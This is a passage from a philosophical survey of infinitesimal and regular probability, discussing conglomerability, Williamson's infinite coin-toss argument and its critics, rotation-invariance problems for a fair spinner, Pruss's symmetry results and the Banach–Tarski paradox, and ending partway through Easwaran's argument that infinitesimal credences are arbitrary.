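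Koopman's axioms also make any two tickets together more likely than one of them alone. A numerical probability that reproduces every such comparison must give each ticket a positive value, which in a fair lottery has to be infinitesimal. The fair lottery therefore already has the problem that infinitesimals represent. Real-valued probabilities have it too, although they assign the same value to some events that the axioms rank differently.

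### Larger partitions

Countable additivity does not guarantee conglomerability for uncountable partitions. In *Nonconglomerability for Countably Additive Measures That Are Not κ-Additive* (2016), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane extend their earlier theorem to any uncountable size κ except the extremely large weakly inaccessible cardinals. If a probability is not additive over collections of size κ, its conditional probabilities violate conglomerability for some partition with at most κ cells. The uniform probability on an interval, for example, is countably additive but not additive over the interval's uncountably many points. The theorem assumes enough measurable sets and conditional probabilities that follow the theory of de Finetti and Dubins, in which they are basic and do not depend on a choice of experiment.

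For example, the Earth's surface, without the poles, can be divided into half circles that run from pole to pole. If the random point on the surface is uniformly distributed along whichever half circle contains it, the probability that it is within 45 degrees of the equator is 1/2 given any half circle, but about 0.71 unconditionally. De Finetti regarded the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox as a failure of conglomerability of this kind.

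The result weakens the case for countable additivity. If violating conglomerability makes a probability irrational, the uniform distribution on an interval is irrational too, at least with this kind of conditional probability. In his later paper, DiBella extends a comparative version of the argument from countable additivity and similarly concludes that fair lotteries on countable sets are no more problematic than continuous uniform distributions.

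Kolmogorov's method, in which conditional probabilities depend on the partition, avoids the failure by giving 0.71 for each half circle. Conditional probabilities can't depend on the partition in this way under a regular hyperreal probability, because the ratio formula fixes the probability given each cell. The countable case is also harder to dismiss in practice. A measurement with limited precision has at most countably many possible results, and a countably additive probability is always conglomerable over these. In Dubins's example, however, conglomerability fails even though a person only has to learn a whole number.

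## The infinite run of heads

The failures of countable additivity and conglomerability involve infinitely many events at once. Timothy Williamson's 2007 paper *How Probable Is an Infinite Sequence of Heads?* raises an objection to infinitesimal probabilities that needs only three events and a little algebra. Someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever. One second after the first toss, someone else starts tossing a second coin, exactly like the first, also once a second forever. From then on the two coins land at the same moments. All the tosses are independent. Consider three events:

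- A: the first coin lands heads on every toss.
- L: the first coin lands heads on every toss after its first.
- B: the second coin lands heads on every toss.

The argument has these premises:

1. Two matching sequences of tosses have the same probability of landing all heads, whatever their starting times.
2. The first toss of a coin lands heads with probability 1/2, independently of the later tosses.
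3. Probabilities obey the ordinary laws of arithmetic.

By premise 1, A and B are equally probable, because each is a complete run of heads by a fair coin and it shouldn't matter that one starts a second later. B and L are also equally probable, because they concern identical coins tossed at exactly the same times. Finally, A happens if the first toss lands heads and L happens, so by premise 2 the probability of A is half that of L. Therefore

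P(A) = P(B) = P(L) = 2P(A),

and subtracting P(A) from both ends gives P(A) = 0.

The standard theory already gives A probability 0. A requires the first n tosses to land heads, so its probability is at most 1/2ⁿ for every n, and the only non-negative real number that small is 0. But the hyperreal numbers obey the same arithmetic as the reals, so 0 is still the only solution of x = 2x. A larger field helps against Pruss's theorem about the number of outcomes, but it doesn't help here. Since a fair coin could land heads every time, the premises imply that regularity fails.

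Most replies reject premise 1. *Symmetry Arguments Against Regular Probability* (Parker 2019) defends the premise by appeal to physics. The laws of physics are the same at all times and places, and the chance of an event depends only on those laws and the local circumstances, such as the coin's shape and the way it is tossed. Two events that differ only in when and where they happen therefore have the same chance. Parker extends this to credences through Lewis's Principal Principle, by which a person's credences should match the chances she knows.

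Parker adds that the fairness and independence of the tosses are not enough to establish premise 1. To get from single tosses to an infinite run, one would need countable additivity, or a rule that the probabilities of infinitely many independent events determine the probability that they all happen. Defenders of regularity would probably reject both.

### The tosses in non-Archimedean probability

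Benci and colleagues construct a NAP model for one coin that satisfies premises 2 and 3. The sample space contains every infinite sequence of heads and tails. They want all sequences to be equally likely and any specified results on n specified tosses to have probability exactly 1/2ⁿ.

Equal weights meet the first requirement. If s is the numerosity of the sample space, each sequence has the infinitesimal probability 1/s. The second requirement depends on the family of finite sets. Benci and colleagues form each set in this family by choosing a number n and a finite collection of infinite sequences as endings. They put every possible string of n results in front of every ending. With k endings, this produces 2ⁿ × k sequences.

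For example, if n is 3, there are eight opening strings, from HHH to TTT. Tosses 1 and 3 both land heads in two of them, HHH and HTH, and therefore in a quarter of the sequences in the set. The share is still a quarter for every larger n, so the generalized limit is exactly 1/4.

In this model, A contains only the sequence HHHH..., so its probability is 1/s. L contains both HHHH... and THHH..., so its probability is 2/s. Since 1/s is half of 2/s, the first toss is independent of the later ones, as premise 2 requires. The event "heads from the eleventh toss on" contains 1,024 sequences, so its probability is 1,024/s, which is still infinitesimal.

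*Remote Possibilities in Branching Time Structures* (Wenmackers, 2024) applies infinitesimal probabilities to whole histories of the world and illustrates this with an infinite sequence of coin tosses. Wenmackers proposes the term "remote possibility" for what lies between the impossible and what has an appreciable chance of happening.

The NAP model shows that a regular probability for the tosses is consistent. In this model L is twice as probable as A, so a defender of regularity still has to explain why two runs of heads that look exactly alike should differ in probability.

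### Does a later start mean fewer tosses?

Ruth Weintraub replied to Williamson in 2008 that the two runs differ, because one is a proper part of the other. Benci and colleagues summarize the point this way: Williamson's argument relies on relabeling the tosses, so that the second becomes the first, the third becomes the second, and so on, but infinitesimal probabilities do not allow this. The relabeling pairs the tosses in A one to one with those in L, but A also requires heads on a toss where L allows either result.

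This answers the comparison of A with L, but the second coin is harder, because neither coin's tosses are part of the other's. Easwaran reports that Weintraub takes B to be more probable than A. The reason must be that the second coin's tossing times are a proper part of the first coin's. This fits the Euclidean principle behind numerosity, since the second coin is tossed one fewer time.

But if B is twice as probable as A, inclusion between sets of tossing times can't explain every resulting difference in probability. Suppose a third coin starts half a second after the first and also lands once a second. Its run of heads cannot be as probable as both A and B, so it must differ in probability from at least one of them. Yet the third coin never lands at the same time as either of the others, so its set of tossing times neither contains theirs nor is contained in them. Counting tosses doesn't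 settle the matter either, because the result depends on when one compares the coins. At every whole second, the third coin has made as many tosses as the second and one fewer than the first. Half a second later, it has made as many as the first and one more than the second.

### Sets of sequences and physical events

Williamson called A and L isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure, because each toss in A corresponds to the next toss in L. In *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument*, Howson (2019) repeats his 2017 objection that the events are not isomorphic, because their members can't be paired one to one. A contains only one sequence of tosses, while L contains two, either of which would win a bet on L.

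Parker answers that Williamson was comparing physical occurrences, not the sets that represent them in a model. L consists of a coin landing heads at certain times and does not include the result of the earlier toss. Describing L as "heads and then all heads, or tails and then all heads" reveals nothing about its structure, just as describing winning the lottery as "winning and having tuna for lunch, or winning and not having tuna for lunch" reveals nothing about the structure of that event.

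Parker seems right about this, and the second coin makes the weakness of Howson's objection clearer. To compare A, L and B in one model, we need outcomes that record the results of both coins. A then contains every outcome in which the first coin always lands heads, whatever the second coin does. All three events now have as many members as there are real numbers, so their members can be paired one to one. Counting sequences still makes L twice as probable as A, but it doesn't determine which of them is as probable as B. NAP permits either answer. B is as probable as A if the finite sets contain equally many sequences for each coin, and as probable as L if they contain twice as many for the first coin, to allow for its extra toss.

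Howson also claims that earlier work had refuted Williamson. The results of the tosses can serve as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, so Bernstein and Wattenberg's 1969 dart model gives the sequences equal infinitesimal probabilities. In 1975, Loeb described a coin tossed η times, where η is an infinite hypernatural number and each sequence of results has probability 1/2^η.

Bernstein and Wattenberg's work shows that regular probabilities for infinite sequences are consistent, but Williamson's conclusion depends on premise 1, which a consistent model can violate. Loeb's example is less relevant because it has a last toss, and the event that every ordinary toss lands heads is external. Loeb's measure gives this event probability 0, because the measure is real-valued and the event requires heads on the first n tosses for every ordinary n.

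Howson accepts that the intuition behind premise 1 is sound. Earlier tosses don't affect later ones, so a given finite pattern of results is equally likely to begin at any toss. A standard theorem shows more generally that, in the usual model of the tosses, shifting any event to later tosses leaves its probability unchanged. For the infinite run of heads, however, the theorem establishes only that 0 equals 0. In *A Better Way of Framing Williamson's Coin-Tossing Argument* (2019), Howson restates Williamson's argument in terms of such shifts, without the claim of isomorphism, and maintains that it still fails.

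Howson argues that infinitesimal probabilities violate the theorem by so little that the error is more than acceptable for empirical purposes. That is reasonable for a calculating tool, but it is a poor defense of regularity, because if infinitesimal errors don't matter, it doesn't matter that the standard theory gives A probability 0 instead of an infinitesimal. Howson would not mind this objection, since he is not trying to save regularity.

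### Two ways of numbering the tosses

In their companion paper, Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers compare Williamson's argument to one about an urn that holds infinitely many tickets for a fair lottery, each with probability e of winning. Someone removes a ticket before the draw. Each remaining ticket now has probability e/(1 − e), which is e divided by the probability that the removed ticket would have lost. But the urn looks the same as before, so each ticket should still have probability e. The two values are equal only if e is 0.

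They respond that the argument mixes two ways of numbering the tickets. If the remaining tickets keep their original numbers, each has probability e/(1 − e). If we renumber them 1, 2, 3, ... and apply the original model, each has probability e. Each result is correct for its own numbering, but it is a mistake to equate them. They argue that Williamson makes the same mistake. The probability of A when we count from the first toss equals that of L when we count from the second, but this doesn't make A and L equally probable in a single model.

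Howson also rejects Williamson's argument but disagrees with this diagnosis. The two-coin version already separates the two sequences of tosses, so he thinks the mistake is treating B and L as qualitatively identical. Parker denies that the argument confuses models. Premise 1 is a claim about what an accurate model must be like, and Williamson supports it with the physical similarity of the runs. Any regular model that covers both A and L must make L more probable, because L includes every possibility in A and at least one more. So if premise 1 is true, every such model is inaccurate.

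Parker also finds a gap in the urn argument that the coin argument does not have. The value e/(1 − e) is correct for a person who learns that a certain ticket has lost. But physically removing the ticket changes the lottery, and the other tickets' chances need not all rise by the same factor. In Williamson's coin example, nobody changes the setup, and all three events concern the same tosses.

Benci and his co-authors could fall back on the view that an infinite process need not have a single best model. Parker thinks this is hard to combine with the aim of describing objective chances, which either stay the same over time or do not. The view is more plausible for credences, because a person's choice of model can express how they compare infinite runs. But premise 1 then limits what regularity can offer, because no regular credences can treat all matching runs of heads alike.

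### Runs that cannot be compared

Easwaran draws the opposite lesson, that the hyperreals make too many distinctions. Intuitively, L is more likely than A, but L is not more likely than B, and B is not more likely than A. No assignment of numbers can reproduce all three judgments, because if L's number is greater than A's, B's must be less than L's or greater than A's.

Easwaran gives all three events credence 0 and uses his containment rule to compare them. L is more likely than A because A is a proper subset of L. B neither contains nor lies within either of the others, so it is incomparable with both. In discussing this example, he doubted that people can tell equally likely events from incomparable ones. On this view, the intuition that B and L are equally likely is only the intuition that neither is more likely than the other, and the first steps in the derivation of P(A) = 2P(A) no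 longer hold if we read it as a ranking of events.

This fits the ranking well, but the problem returns for conditional credences. Suppose a reliable witness reports that L or B has happened. If we should treat matching tosses equally, L and B now each have probability 1/2. (Both may have happened, but given either one, the other still has probability 0.) A accounts for half of L's probability, so it has probability 1/4. If the witness then adds that A or B has happened, only A's 1/4 and B's 1/2 remain, so A now has probability 1/3. But A and B are complete runs of heads by two identical coins, so each should have probability 1/2.

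This calculation uses real numbers and the axioms for Popper functions, with no infinitesimals. Easwaran's other rule, which compares two events given that at least one of them happens, therefore needs an exception. He notes that the rule preserves the intuitions if the probabilities of A given "A or B" and of L given "L or B" are both undefined. But then a person who learned that A or B had happened would have no defined credence in A. This is awkward for Easwaran, who answered Lewis's argument from learning by saying that basic conditional credences let a person respond to any evidence she regards as possible.

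Bottazzi and Katz quote Pruss's conclusion that basic conditional probabilities and qualitative rankings also require us to abandon some intuitive symmetries, so infinitesimals are not the only source of the difficulty. Pruss takes this as a reason to prefer the standard theory, which keeps more of the symmetries, including those of a spinner that stops at a random point.

### Are the tosses numbered 1, 2, 3, ...?

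Bottazzi and Katz apply their defense of hyperfinite sample spaces to this example. They argue that numbering the tosses by the natural numbers is already a choice of mathematical model, drawing on the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's distinction between a basic model of a phenomenon and the more elaborate theory that scientists later apply to it. They add that even if the universe were infinite, nothing guarantees that its events could be shifted by one place, as every natural number n can be shifted to n + 1.

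A hyperfinite model numbers the tosses 1, 2, ..., H, where H is an infinite hypernatural number. Removing the first toss leaves H − 1 tosses, so A has probability 1/2^H and L has probability 1/2^(H−1), which is twice as large. The two runs now have different lengths, so they are no longer isomorphic. If the second coin stops at the same moment as the first, it is tossed H − 1 times, and B is as probable as L. If it continues for one more second, it is tossed H times, and B is as probable as A. In either case, Premise 1 applies to only one of the two comparisons, B with L or B with A.

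The hyperfinite model thus shows that Williamson's argument requires sequences with no end. Bottazzi and Katz add that Parker's later version of the example, which uses special relativity, also assumes an eternal sequence of tosses. But Williamson stipulated such a sequence, and the hyperfinite model replaces it with a different one, as it does with God's lottery. A defender of NAP can hardly call the stipulation unrealistic, since the theory's main example, the lottery on the natural numbers, is no more physically realistic than a coin tossed forever.

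### Tosses at infinite times

Hypernatural numbers also seem to offer a direct proof that A has a positive probability. Easwaran presents it to show that it proves too much. Suppose the first coin's tosses continue through the infinite hypernatural seconds, and let N be one of these. If the coin lands heads on every toss up to N, it lands heads on every ordinary toss, so A happens. The probability of heads on the first N tosses seems to be 1/2^N, which is a positive infinitesimal. A must be at least as probable, so its probability is not 0.

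The same reasoning works for any positive infinitesimal e. For every positive real number x, some whole-number power of 2 lies between x/2 and x. By transfer, some 2^N lies between 1/(2e) and 1/e. N is infinite because 2^N is. The probability of heads on the first N tosses is 1/2^N, which is at least e, so P(A) is also at least e.

P(A) would therefore be at least as large as every infinitesimal. But it is also at most 1/2ⁿ for every ordinary n, so it would have to be infinitesimal. Then 2P(A) would also be infinitesimal and larger than P(A), a contradiction. The result resembles Pruss's claim that every infinitesimal is too small for a ticket in a fair lottery.

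Easwaran traces the contradiction to the set of ordinary natural numbers, which is external. The proof that the first N tosses all land heads with probability 1/2^N uses induction. The formula holds for one toss, and if it holds for N tosses, it holds for N + 1, because the next toss halves the probability. But in the hyperreals, induction is valid only for internal sets. The set of ordinary natural numbers contains 1, and N + 1 whenever it contains N, yet it leaves out all the infinite hypernaturals.

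A model in which induction holds for all its sets therefore cannot include the set of ordinary natural numbers. P(A) is undefined in such a model, because A requires heads on exactly the tosses in that set. A model that does include the set lacks full induction, so we can no longer use induction to prove that the first N tosses all land heads with probability 1/2^N when N is infinite. The argument needs both the set and full induction in the same model, so it does not show that P(A) is positive or that P(A) is larger than every infinitesimal.

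Easwaran concludes that calculation inside a hyperreal model never gives an infinitesimal probability to an event that we can describe without mentioning hyperreal numbers. The probability that the first 739 tosses land heads is the same real number as in the standard theory, by transfer. The probability that the first N tosses land heads can be infinitesimal, but only because we describe the event using an infinite number N. The event that every ordinary toss lands heads has no probability inside the model.

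NAP assigns 1/s to A from outside the model, by taking a generalized limit over finite sets of ordinary infinite sequences. It doesn't rely on calculations of this kind or on tosses at infinite times. Easwaran recognizes that Bernstein and Wattenberg's probabilities also come from outside the model. He has a different objection to such assignments, that no physical facts about a person could make her credence one infinitesimal rather than another.

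## Rotations and the fair spinner

Williamson's example needs a coin tossed forever, but a single spin of a pointer leads to a similar conflict between regularity and symmetry. In 2010 Martin Barrett described a fair spinner, a perfectly sharp, nearly frictionless pointer on a circular disk. The pointer comes to rest at a random point of the circumference, and each point corresponds to a number from 0 up to but not including 1.

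According to Bottazzi and Katz, Barrett assumes that the pointer's starting position affects neither the chance that it stops in a given set of points nor whether it can stop there. Barrett also assumes that rotating the scale by any angle leaves these chances and possibilities unchanged, and that the pointer can stop on at least one exact point. Since a rotation can carry that point to any other, the pointer can stop on any point. Regularity then requires every point to have a positive probability.

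### One irrational rotation

A probability is invariant under a rotation if every event has the same probability as its rotated copy. Let x be any point of the circle, and let T be the rotation by one radian, about 57 degrees. Applying T again and again produces the set

A = {x, Tx, T²x, T³x, ...}.

These points are all different, because if two of them coincided, a whole number of radians would equal a whole number of full turns, and π would be rational. Rotating the whole set by one radian moves each point to the next one on the list, so the rotated set TA is {Tx, T²x, T³x, ...}, which is A without x.

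If the probability is invariant under T, then P(TA) = P(A). But A consists of x and TA, so P(A) = P({x}) + P(TA). Subtracting gives P({x}) = 0, which contradicts regularity.

The proof adds only two probabilities, so it needs no rule for infinite sums, and no choice of number system can avoid its conclusion. Parker (2012), in *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities*, points out that the values need not even form a field, as long as adding a positive value to any value makes it larger.

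The argument does not apply to rotations by a rational fraction of a turn. If T is a quarter turn, four applications return x to its starting point, so T leaves the set {x, Tx, T²x, T³x} unchanged instead of removing a point. This is why Bernstein and Wattenberg could make their dart's probabilities exactly invariant under rational shifts, but only approximately invariant under irrational ones.

### Parker's rigid motions

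Parker extends the argument from rotations to the other rigid motions, which are shifts and reflections. Suppose a random point lies in the interval from 0 to 1. Moving every point a distance c to the right, with points that pass 1 reentering at 0, works like a rotation. This move combines two shifts, one to the right for the points below 1 − c and one to the left for the rest. If c is irrational, the combined move changes the probability of some set, so at least one of the two shifts changes the probability of the part of that set it moves. Each shift is a combination of two reflections, so some reflection also changes a probability.

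A defender of regularity can reply that A should be more likely than TA, because it contains one more point. Parker answers by cutting A into pieces, using seven equal arcs of the circle. Each arc is about 0.9 radians long, so a rotation by one radian moves it completely off its old position. If all seven parts of A kept their probabilities when rotated, A and TA would have the same total probability. At least one part therefore differs in probability from its rotated copy, although the two have the same shape. Because they do not overlap, Weintraub's reply to Williamson, that one run of tosses is a proper part of the other, does not apply to them.

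Unlike Vitali's sets, the sets in these examples are countable, and a simple rule generates them without the axiom of choice. The standard theory assigns each of them probability 0.

Parker concludes that if physical chances are regular, then either such sets have no chances, the laws of physics differ between places or times, or the laws do not determine the chances. In one of his examples, a needle turns at constant speed while pairs of particles spontaneously appear in a vacuum elsewhere. It seems that a pair should be as likely to appear while the needle points in a direction in A as in a direction in TA, but regularity rules this out.

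Parker's later reply to critics is more cautious, granting that the success of the vacuum example is debatable. He knows of no standard physical principle that guarantees that a perfectly symmetric spinner or dart throw is possible, and claims only that it plausibly is. This is still a serious problem for anyone who holds that all chances must be regular, because a single possible spinner with exactly symmetric chances would be a counterexample. Parker reports that Hofweber prefers to deny that laws and local circumstances determine chances.

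For credences, Parker appeals to Jaynes's view that a person's probabilities should respect the symmetries of a problem. On this view, if someone doesn't know how a dartboard is oriented, their credences should not depend on its orientation. Even someone who rejects this as a general rule can still find it odd that regularity rules out such credences for everyone.

Another reply is that the events are too artificial to matter. A and its complement both have points in every arc, however short, so no measurement of limited precision could establish that the pointer had stopped in A. Parker admits he is not certain whether such events have meaningful probabilities, but he observes that philosophers introduced infinitesimal probabilities to handle exact dart throws and infinite lotteries, which are also idealized. If idealized examples do not count, we lose the main reason for using infinitesimal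 probabilities.

### Which symmetries can survive?

In the corrected version of *Non-Classical Probabilities Invariant Under Symmetries*, Pruss (2020) determines exactly when this kind of conflict arises. He compares regular hyperreal probabilities with Popper functions and with regular rankings of events, assuming in each case that every subset of the sample space is an event.

A regular hyperreal probability can be invariant under a group of symmetries exactly when no set can be cut into finitely many pieces that the symmetries rearrange into a proper subset of it. On the circle, A violates this condition with just one piece. Equivalently, repeatedly applying any finite list of the symmetries to any outcome must produce only finitely many outcomes. Then any finite selection of outcomes is contained in a finite set that the listed symmetries leave unchanged. Counting elements of these finite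 sets gives invariant probabilities, and an ultrafilter combines them into a single probability. Pruss proves that regular rankings require the same condition, even if they leave some events incomparable.

Popper functions can be invariant under a weaker condition, namely that no nonempty set has two disjoint parts that can each be rearranged into the whole set. If such a set existed, each part would have probability 1 given the set, so their union would have probability 2, which is impossible. The table shows some of Pruss's results.

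| Random process | Symmetries | Invariant Popper function? | Invariant regular hyperreal probability or ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery on any infinite set | Rearranging finitely many tickets | Yes | Yes |
| Infinitely many coin tosses | Swapping heads and tails on any chosen tosses | Yes | Yes |
| Lottery on all integers, positive and negative | Shifts | Yes | No |
| Coin tosses without beginning or end | Shifts | Yes | No |
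| Coin tosses without beginning or end | Shifts, and swaps on finitely many tosses | No | No |
| Spinner | Rotations | Yes | No |
| Random point on a sphere | Rotations | No | No |
| Random point in a square | Rigid motions | No | No |

Given A, an invariant Popper function for the spinner assigns probability 1 to TA and probability 0 to x. Under the conditionality rule that Thong considers, x is still more likely than the impossible event, but A is no more likely than TA.

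If the tosses have no beginning or end and the symmetries include swapping heads and tails on a single toss, Williamson's example also rules out Popper functions that respect those symmetries. Let E be the event that every toss from toss 2 onward lands heads. E has two parts, one in which toss 1 lands heads and one in which it lands tails. Shifting the heads part by one toss turns it into E. Swapping the result of toss 1 turns the tails part into the heads part, which the same shift turns into E. Each part would therefore have to be as likely as E.

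A weaker symmetry requirement for rankings is that shifting two events by the same amount never changes which is more likely. This allows an event to be more or less likely than its shifted copy. Regular rankings that meet this requirement exist for the lottery on all the integers, but Pruss proves that any complete one must either rank every set of the form "all integers from n up" above every set of the form "all integers below m", or do the reverse. In one of his examples, all single integers are equally likely, yet the sparse set 4, 16, 256, 65,536, ... is more likely than the set of all negative integers, so the lottery is not fair in any ordinary sense.

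Pruss finds the symmetries in the table's "no" rows just as intuitive as those in the "yes" rows, so giving up symmetries only where necessary seems ad hoc. He counts this in favor of the standard theory, whose usual probabilities for the spinner, the sphere and the coin tosses keep all the listed symmetries. The standard theory does not have this advantage for the integers, where it allows no fair lottery. Pruss also proves that the problematic sets can always be countable. In the spinner example, the standard theory avoids the difficulty by giving A and TA the same probability, 0.

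### The Banach–Tarski paradox

The Banach–Tarski paradox rules out all three kinds of invariant probability on the sphere. By this theorem, a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces that can be rotated and shifted to form two balls of the original size, so the pieces cannot all have volumes that stay the same when they move. The usual proof needs the axiom of choice, so one might hope to avoid the paradox by rejecting that axiom.

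Pruss (2013) shows that a defender of regularity cannot do this while giving every set a probability. He considers a complete ranking of the subsets of the interval from 0 to 1 in which a set never ranks below any of its subsets. In addition, if A and B are disjoint, nonempty sets and A ranks no higher than B, then their union ranks strictly above A. Any regular probability that is defined on all these subsets and takes values in an ordered field gives such a ranking. Pruss proves, without the axiom of choice, that if such a ranking exists, the Banach–Tarski paradox follows. The paradox is false in Solovay's model, where every set of real numbers has an ordinary length, so no regular probability of this kind exists there.

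Bottazzi and Katz object that Pruss must be relying on unstated assumptions. They point to a version of infinitesimal analysis that proves nothing about ordinary sets that set theory without the axiom of choice doesn't already prove, and which therefore cannot prove the paradox. In this theory, a finite set F with a nonstandard number of elements can contain all the standard real numbers, and each can have probability 1/|F|. However, Pruss does state the relevant assumption, that the ranking exists as an ordinary mathematical object and covers every subset. The two results are compatible because the theory cannot turn its counts into such a ranking. If it could, it could also prove the paradox.

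### What hyperfinite spinners preserve

Bottazzi and Katz accept that no hyperfinite spinner is invariant under every real rotation. A rotation that leaves a set of N points on the circle unchanged must be a whole-number multiple of 1/N of a turn. By transfer, this also holds when N is infinite. A ratio of two hypernatural numbers never equals an irrational real number, so a rotation by an irrational fraction of a turn cannot leave a hyperfinite set of points unchanged.

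The simplest hyperfinite spinner has H equally spaced points, each with probability 1/H. Bottazzi and Katz (2020), in *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes*, choose H = m!, where m is an infinite hypernatural, to make the model exactly invariant under all rational rotations. Every ordinary whole number q then divides H, so rotating by p/q of a turn moves each point exactly pH/q places. The probability of an arc differs from its length by at most an infinitesimal.

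This model is regular for its own H points, but not for the real points of the circle. For example, none of the H points lies exactly 1/√2 of the way around, so that outcome gets probability 0. The model also gives the rational points probability 1, because all H points belong to the extension of the rational numbers, but the length of the rational points is 0. Bottazzi and Katz therefore go too far when they state that the model agrees, up to an infinitesimal, with Lebesgue measure (the standard theory's measure of length) on every set that has one.

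A better choice of points solves both problems. In their 2025 paper, Bottazzi and Katz state a compatibility theorem that requires only a suitable hyperfinite set, such as Bernstein and Wattenberg's set F. With F, rational rotations still leave all probabilities exactly the same, every nonempty set of real points has positive probability, and probabilities match Lebesgue measure up to an infinitesimal. Rotating A by one radian changes its probability by exactly the probability of one point.

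Barrett had concluded that invariance under rational rotations was the most that a spinner containing all the real points could have. Bottazzi and Katz reply with a second compatibility theorem, which applies to any family of measurable sets that is closed under the usual set operations, contains every arc that includes its starting point but not its endpoint, and contains no nonempty set of length 0. For any such family, some hyperfinite spinner gives exactly the same probability to any two members of the same length. Rotating a member by any angle, rational or irrational, therefore leaves its probability exactly the same, as long as the rotated set is also in the family. The spinner remains regular and agrees with Lebesgue measure up to an infinitesimal. But the theorem does not guarantee that rational rotations preserve the probabilities of sets outside the family.

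The underlying result comes from the theory of numerosity, which Benci, Bottazzi and Di Nasso (2014) apply to the real line in *Some applications of numerosities in measure theory*. They assign a size to every set of real numbers such that each single point has size 1 and intervals [a, b) of equal length have exactly equal sizes. Since q such intervals of length 1/q make up [0, 1), each has exactly 1/q of its size. An interval of rational length p/q therefore has exactly p/q of the size of [0, 1).

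Countable sets have length 0, so the family in the second theorem leaves out A, TA and Parker's pieces. It cannot even contain the same arc both with and without an endpoint, because the two differ by a single point. Bottazzi and Katz acknowledge that leaving out sets like A can be regarded as a weakness, because most symmetry arguments depend on them, but they fairly complain that critics overlook how much symmetry remains. The theorem shows that regularity is compatible with exact uniformity for arcs, but it does not affect the proof about A.

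Another result does concern sets of length 0. Some of these, such as the Cantor set and other fractals, have a positive, finite size under Hausdorff measures, which generalize length to fractional dimensions. A single hyperfinite spinner can match all of these measures up to an infinitesimal. For example, given that the pointer stops in the Cantor set, it is equally likely to stop in either half, up to an infinitesimal difference. The standard theory's ratio formula leaves this conditional probability undefined. Exact invariance under all rotations is still impossible.

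Restricting the events further does remove the conflict. Bottazzi and Katz consider finite unions of arcs and single points. On this family, one can define a regular probability that is invariant under every rotation, using a single infinitesimal e and no ultrafilter. An arc that includes exactly one of its endpoints has probability equal to its length as a fraction of the circumference. Each additional point adds e, and each missing point subtracts e. A quarter of the circle then has probability 1/4 + e with both endpoints and 1/4 − e with neither, and any set of n points has probability ne. These probabilities don't depend on where the arcs and points are, so rotations don't change them. However, A has no probability, and neither does the event that the pointer stops at a rational point. This is Parker's option of denying that such events have chances.

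### Does Lebesgue measure have the same problems?

Bottazzi and Katz also argue that the criticism applies to real-valued measures. Given the axiom of choice, Lebesgue measure leaves some sets without a length, including Vitali's, and it is not the only real-valued measure that satisfies Barrett's assumptions. Certain sets without a length can be given measure 0 in an extension of Lebesgue measure that remains countably additive and invariant. No such extension covers every set, because Vitali's argument applies to all of them. If only finite additivity is required, some extensions cover every subset of the circle and are invariant under all rotations, but the assumptions do not single out one of them. Bottazzi and Katz conclude that physical intuitions about the spinner do not determine a unique model, with or without infinitesimals.

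This is a reasonable answer to critics who fault only hyperreal models for not being unique, but it does not answer the symmetry objection. All the extensions are invariant under every rotation, so someone who wants full symmetry can use any of them. They differ only on sets that have no Lebesgue measure. A and TA both have Lebesgue measure 0, so every extension gives them probability 0. A regular probability that gives values to both sets has to give them different values. The finitely additive extensions also measure every set, so real-valued models of the spinner don't have to leave any set unmeasured. These extensions give up countable additivity, but so do regular hyperreal probabilities.

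Bottazzi and Katz reply more convincingly that physical spinners may never be exactly invariant under irrational rotations. No experiment could detect an infinitesimal departure from symmetry. But like Howson's appeal to negligible errors, this reply weakens the case for regular chances as much as the case for symmetric ones.

Experiments need not constrain a person's credences in this way. Someone who knows nothing about the spinner's orientation has a reason to treat A and TA as equally likely. She also has a reason to think A more likely, since it includes one more possibility, and she cannot do both. If she prefers symmetry, she can use an invariant Popper function, which still ranks every point above the impossible event and gives her a credence whatever she learns. For the spinner, she can therefore keep much of what made regularity attractive without infinitesimals, but this solution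 does not work for a random point on a sphere.

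## Whether infinitesimal probabilities are arbitrary

Bottazzi and Katz prove that suitable hyperfinite spinners exist, but many different ones meet the same conditions, and they can give the same point different infinitesimal probabilities. Similarly, the even numbers in a lottery can have probability exactly 1/2 or slightly less, depending on the ultrafilter. Critics mean different things when they call such values arbitrary. Hájek objects that nobody can say which infinitesimal they are assigning. Easwaran argues that no physical fact could make a person's credence one infinitesimal rather than another, and Pruss argues that the person would have no reason to prefer one over another. Adam Elga argues that infinitesimal chances are too unconstrained to help explain what laws of nature are.

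### Can anyone specify an infinitesimal?

The usual construction of the hyperreals needs a free ultrafilter, and the existence of free ultrafilters follows from the axiom of choice. Easwaran notes that a weaker principle, the Boolean prime ideal theorem, is enough. But this theorem also cannot be proved in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), which is standard set theory without the axiom of choice. It is consistent with ZF that no hyperreal field exists.

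In 2004 Vladimir Kanovei and Saharon Shelah proved that, given the axiom of choice, a formula of set theory defines a particular hyperreal field. Their construction uses all the free ultrafilters on the natural numbers together, in a definable order, so it doesn't have to pick one. Pruss concludes that the axiom of choice is no obstacle to specifying a hyperreal field, and that, for all anyone knows, we can specify particular infinitesimals too. For example, Kurt Gödel's axiom of constructibility, which is consistent with the usual axioms, implies that some formula arranges all sets in a definite order. If this axiom is true, we can use the first free ultrafilter in that order, and the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... then represents a particular infinitesimal.

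Karel Hrbacek and Katz avoid the axiom of choice in their theories SPOT and SCOT, which Bottazzi and Katz describe. Like Nelson's, these theories add the word "standard" to ordinary mathematics. SPOT proves the same theorems of ordinary mathematics as ZF, and SCOT proves the same ones as ZF with dependent choice, a weak principle that allows an infinite sequence of choices in which each depends on the earlier ones. In SCOT one can count the elements of a suitable finite set to get a probability that is positive for every standard point and infinitely close to Lebesgue measure.

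These theories remove the dependence on ultrafilters, but they do not make infinitesimals easier to name. By transfer, any number with an ordinary mathematical definition is standard, so no infinitesimal has one. Hájek's complaint therefore still applies, although it is unclear how much it matters. Most real numbers have no definition either, since there are only countably many definitions, and we do not conclude from this that credences cannot be real numbers. Being able to define a value would also not justify using it. For example, being first in Gödel's order does not make a free ultrafilter more relevant to a lottery than the second.

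### What could make a credence infinitesimal?

Easwaran's argument does not depend on whether anyone can name the value. It has four premises:

1. A person's credences depend entirely on physical facts. Some function takes a complete mathematical description of the physical world, a person and a proposition, and gives that person's credence in the proposition.
2. This function is not so complex that its existence is independent of ZF, meaning that ZF can neither prove nor refute it.
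3. Real numbers are enough to describe all physical quantities completely.
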